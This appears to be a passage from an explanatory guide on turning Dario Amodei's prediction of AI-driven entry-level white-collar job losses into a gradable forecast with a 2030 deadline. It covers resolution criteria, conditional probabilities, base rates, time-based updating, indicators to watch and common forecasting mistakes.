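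Falling prices can also bring deployment forward. Clients care about the cost of an acceptable result, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. On the Remote Labor Index, an acceptable result from the best agent of mid-2026 could cost about $950, compared with $200 from a person. If an attempt cost a third as much and the success rate doubled, the agent's result would cost $158, less than the person's. Neither change is extreme for a field in which the best score on this index rose sixfold in less than a year.

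The best agents are still expensive to use heavily. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. That is $48,000 a month over 20 working days, which few other employers would pay for one person's software. If the price of the same work halved every six months, it would fall to $3,000 a month in two years. A forecaster who assumed October's prices would conclude that most firms could never afford to work this way.

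## Putting probabilities on a new deadline

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The five years end in 2030, so a judge can still define what would count as the prediction coming true, and estimate its probability, before anyone knows the outcome.

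### What Amodei said

Axios gave those numbers in its own words. The nearest direct quotation describes a possible future in which the economy grows 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

Amodei repeated the prediction in a television interview that November, and again at Davos and in an essay in January 2026. His own wording was often milder than the press's. In the interview he said it was hard to imagine that there wouldn't be "some significant job impact", but Quartz wrote that he argues AI "will erase half" of the jobs. In the January essay, quoted at length in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicted half of the jobs "being disrupted", which Fortune (2026) described as a prediction that they will be "eliminated". A job can be disrupted without being eliminated, as when agents take over a junior accountant's bookkeeping and she advises clients instead.

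Amodei sounded more hopeful by the spring. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do the other 10% and become ten times as productive. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that this speed could still cause "big disruption". In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", without giving a number or a date.

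If every repetition starts a new five-year period, the prediction can never fail. The original deadline is May 2030, and the January version runs until January 2031. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* presented the year-old television interview as a warning about "the next five years", which a reader would take to mean late 2031. A judge should hold the original prediction to May 2030 and grade the later versions separately.

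### A criterion from official statistics

American statistics don't record whether a job is entry-level, so the judge needs a substitute. The household survey behind the unemployment rate does record age and occupation, and Axios mentions technology, finance, law and consulting. One workable criterion has three conditions, all to be met by May 2030:

- The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 who work in management, business and finance, computing, engineering, law or office support averages, over three months, no more than half its level in the same months of the year to May 2025.
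- The national unemployment rate averages at least 10% over three months.
- AI accounts for at least half of the rise in unemployment.

Age is an imperfect proxy for career stage, because a 40-year-old who changes career may also start in an entry-level job. Using the share of the age group that is employed at least prevents a fall in the number of young people from looking like a loss of jobs.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would not necessarily raise unemployment to 10–20%. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, and the losses would add at most half of these jobs' share of the workforce to that rate, even if nobody who lost one found other work. That share would have to be at least 12% for unemployment to reach 10%, and at least 32% for it to reach 20%. The upper end of Amodei's range is therefore plausible only if many other people lose their jobs too.

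### What counts as caused by AI

Since 1948, unemployment has averaged 10% or more over three months only twice, in 1982–83 and 2020, and new technology caused neither episode. At that rate, the chance of another by May 2030 is about 8%. If one occurred, a judge could easily credit Amodei with predicting what was only an ordinary recession, unless the judge also had to test whether AI caused the unemployment.

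Comparing unemployment across occupations is a better test than using companies' explanations for layoffs, which aren't reliable enough. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes such a comparison by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. He found that unemployment had not worsened for workers in jobs with many tasks that people automate with Claude, relative to workers in less exposed jobs.

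To illustrate the comparison, suppose national unemployment rises from 4% to 10%. Suppose also that 40% of workers are in exposed occupations, where unemployment rises from 2.5% to 14.5%, while among the other 60% it rises from 5% to 7%. A general slump explains the two-point rise that both groups share. AI explains the exposed group's extra ten points, which add 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to the national rate. AI then accounts for four of the six points by which national unemployment rose, so the condition holds.

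This method can underestimate AI's effect. If accountants who lose their jobs to AI stop eating out, waiters may lose theirs too, but the calculation counts those losses as part of the slump. It also misses graduates who have never worked, because official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job. That may be why Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework from June, could cite evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations, while McCrory saw no difference in unemployment. The condition about 22- to 27-year-olds covers these graduates because it measures employment. The judge should also settle the list of exposed occupations now, preferably using one that an AI company didn't write.

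### Three conditional steps

Amodei separates capability from adoption. In the January essay, he wrote that he expects AI that could do most or all jobs "in much less than 5 years", but his forecast allows up to five years because some businesses will take years to adopt it. A forecaster can add a third step for what happens to employment after adoption. The probabilities below are illustrative.

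- **Capability, 0.7:** by the end of 2028, agents can do most of the work in half of entry-level white-collar jobs, to a standard that employers accept.
- **Adoption, 0.4:** if they can, employers use them for most of that work by early 2030.
- **Net job loss, 0.3:** if employers do, half of the jobs disappear and unemployment reaches 10%, mostly because of AI.

The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084, or about 8%.

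The probability for adoption may be too high. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the share of working hours that involve AI to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. If they are right, agents are unlikely to be doing most of the work in half of all entry-level office jobs by then. But AI companies' revenue has repeatedly grown faster than forecasters expected.

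Net job loss depends heavily on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes each worker *k* times as productive and the price falls to 1/*k* of what it was. If demand has a price elasticity of ε, customers buy *k*^ε times as much, and the number of workers changes by a factor of

*k*^ε / *k* = *k*^(ε − 1)

In Amodei's example, *k* is 10. Employment falls by half with an elasticity of 0.7 (10^−0.3 = 0.5), stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 58% with 1.2. The calculation assumes that wages are the only cost and that firms pass on the whole saving, but it shows how Amodei can describe both a jobs crisis and a boom without contradicting himself. His remark about speed also matters, because customers need time to find new uses for cheap legal advice, while a law firm can stop hiring immediately.

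### Changing one input

| Assumption (all illustrative) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 8% |
| Capability is certain | 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |
| Adoption is half as likely | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 4% |
| Net job loss is twice as likely | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 17% |
| An enthusiast's view of all three | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 46% |

Capability affects the estimate least, because agents are already likely to be good enough. Someone who reads about an impressive new model and becomes certain of this should raise the estimate only from 8% to 12%. News about how customers and employers behave can change it much more.

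Splitting the claim further can make almost anything look unlikely. Suppose a forecaster divides adoption into four steps: managers trust the agents, lawyers approve them, insurers cover their mistakes and firms reorganise. If she gives each step a probability of 0.7, adoption falls from 0.4 to 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and the final answer from 8% to 5%. But lawyers are more likely to approve something that managers already trust. If each later step has a probability of 0.85 once the earlier ones have happened, adoption comes to 0.7 × 0.85³ = 0.43, close to her original 0.4. People also tend to hedge by giving even near-certain steps 90%, and ten of those multiply to 35%.

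A chain of steps also gives too low an answer because it leaves out other routes to the same result. Axios reported that chief executives were discussing whether to pause hiring until they knew if AI could do the work better, so entry-level jobs could disappear before agents are good enough to replace anyone. If this route has a 3% chance of meeting the criterion in the 30% of cases where capability falls short, it adds 0.3 × 0.03, or about one percentage point.

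### A base rate from past declines

From December 2026, half of the entry-level jobs would have to disappear in about three and a half years, a decline of 18% a year. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, or 4% a year, and that took automation, Chinese competition and two recessions. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, or about 3% a year. Bank tellers kept most of their jobs when cash machines arrived, and Lichtenberg notes that the sharp fall in teller jobs took two decades.

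Single occupations can shrink faster. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, and most of the operators' jobs there disappeared. But young women's overall employment did not fall, because secretarial and service work grew. This is a reason to think AI could eliminate half of the jobs in some categories without raising unemployment to 10%.

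There have been about fifteen separate five-year periods since 1948, and in none of them did the United States lose half of such a large group of jobs. That doesn't make the probability zero. A standard rule for such cases, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised, estimates the probability as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *s* is the number of times the event has happened and *n* is the number of chances it has had. This gives 1/17, or 6%, for five years, and about 4% for three and a half.

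Averaging the 8% from the three steps with the 4% from history gives 6%. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier technology could give the three steps three-quarters of the weight, but that would raise the answer only to 7%. The weights matter more for the enthusiast's estimate, which falls from 46% to 25% in an equal average. She would reply that no technology since 1948 could do most office work, so the fifteen periods are weak evidence. Arithmetic can't settle this, but she should say how much weight she gives the past.

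### Updating as the years pass

A forecast should change even when nothing happens. Imagine 100 predictions that each have a 50% chance of coming true within five years, with ten coming true each year. After the first year, 90 are still open and 40 of them will come true, so the probability for each is 40/90, or 44%. In general,

new probability = probability left / (1 − probability used up)

How quickly the probability falls depends on when the forecaster expected the event. The table compares two illustrative cases, an even spread over the five years and a spread weighted toward the later years, which puts 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points on successive years.

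| Years without the event | Even spread | Later spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 29% | 41% |
| 4 | 17% | 29% |

Amodei said "one to five years", so a first year with few job losses is hardly evidence against him. Someone who expected the jobs to disappear by 2026 should have changed her mind by now.

The 6% covers only the time left after December 2026, so it already accounts for the quiet eighteen months before then. Reducing it again for those months would count the same evidence twice. A forecaster might put one percentage point on the period to May 2028, two on the following year and three on the time remaining after that. If nothing has happened by May 2028, the estimate becomes 5/99, or about 5%. If nothing has still happened a year later, it becomes 3/97, or about 3%.

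These updates use only the passage of time. If hiring collapses in 2027, the estimate should rise even though the deadline is closer.

### What to watch, and when

According to Axios, Amodei and others expected employers to stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their staff with agents. If they are right, hiring should fall before layoffs rise, and unemployment should rise last.

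Hiring had not fallen by the autumn of 2026. UA.News' *US unemployment falls to 4.1% amid layoffs and automation* reports that job openings rose by 333,000 in September to 7.5 million, and that hires also rose. New claims for unemployment benefit in late November were the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). In a possible warning sign, Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, said Procter & Gamble and Allstate had hinted that AI was behind large cuts, whereas until then mostly technology companies had blamed it.

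The unemployment rate alone can mislead. It fell to 4% in November even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs, partly because people left the labour force (PBS News, *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns*, 2026). Graduates who give up looking for office work and go back to university wouldn't be counted as unemployed. Anthropic suggests also watching participation, underemployment, wages and the share of national income that goes to workers.

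Public fear is a poor guide to future unemployment. In the New York Federal Reserve's survey, expectations of higher unemployment a year ahead reached 45.3%, the highest since April 2020. But unemployment fell by more than half in the year after April 2020.

The dates and thresholds below are illustrative, but a forecaster should write down something similar before the data arrive.

| When | What to check | What would raise the estimate |
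|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Openings and hires in finance, information and professional services | Both down by a fifth in a year, with other industries steady |
| July 2027 | Unemployment in exposed and less exposed occupations | A gap of two points more than in 2025 |
| March 2028 | The national unemployment rate | Above 5% and rising |
| June 2029 | The share of 22- to 27-year-olds in the chosen occupations | Down by a quarter since 2025 |
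| June 2030 | All three conditions, using data for May | The judge grades the prediction |

The March 2028 date assumes unemployment would rise as fast as it did in the financial crisis, when it took 22 months to go from 5% to 10%. At that pace, going from 4% to 10% would take about 26 months, so the rise would have to begin by early 2028. It could start later if AI replaced people "almost overnight", as Axios put it, but only the pandemic has raised American unemployment that fast since the Second World War.

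### Published forecasts

Few people have published probabilities for these outcomes, but Guive Assadi wrote in 2025 that there was less than a 30% chance of American unemployment being above 10% for any six-month period in the next five years. His forecast covers every cause, including ordinary recessions. Since 1948, unemployment has stayed above 10% for six months in a row only in 1982–83, which suggests a chance of about 6% over five years without AI. Adding the 6% for AI gives roughly 12%, well below his 30% limit. But "less than 30%" could mean 29% or 2%, so his forecast is only weak support for putting the AI figure as low as 6%.

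McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". This fits an estimate that puts hardly any probability on the period before mid-2027. McCrory and Amodei could both be right, since Amodei's deadline is almost three years later.

Matthew Barnett, another forecaster on the same list as Assadi, expects that labour-force participation won't fall by more than half, from about 62% of adults to below 31%, by 2029. People looking for work count as participating, so even 20% unemployment wouldn't prove him wrong. His forecast rules out an outcome far more extreme than the one Amodei predicts, so it hardly helps to test the 6%.

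### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Grading the headline instead of the statement | "Could" has become "will", or the key number isn't in quotation marks |
| Letting the deadline slide | The prediction is still "within five years" a year later |
| Going straight from test scores to unemployment | The argument mentions benchmarks but no employers or customers |
| Treating linked steps as independent | The probability of adoption would be the same if agents were useless |
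| Splitting the claim too finely | Every step looks likely, but the product is close to zero |
| Using one famous case as the base rate | Another reasonable case gives a completely different answer |
| Blaming AI for a recession | Builders lose their jobs as fast as accountants |
| Ignoring elapsed time | The probability stays the same as the deadline gets closer, with no new evidence to support it |
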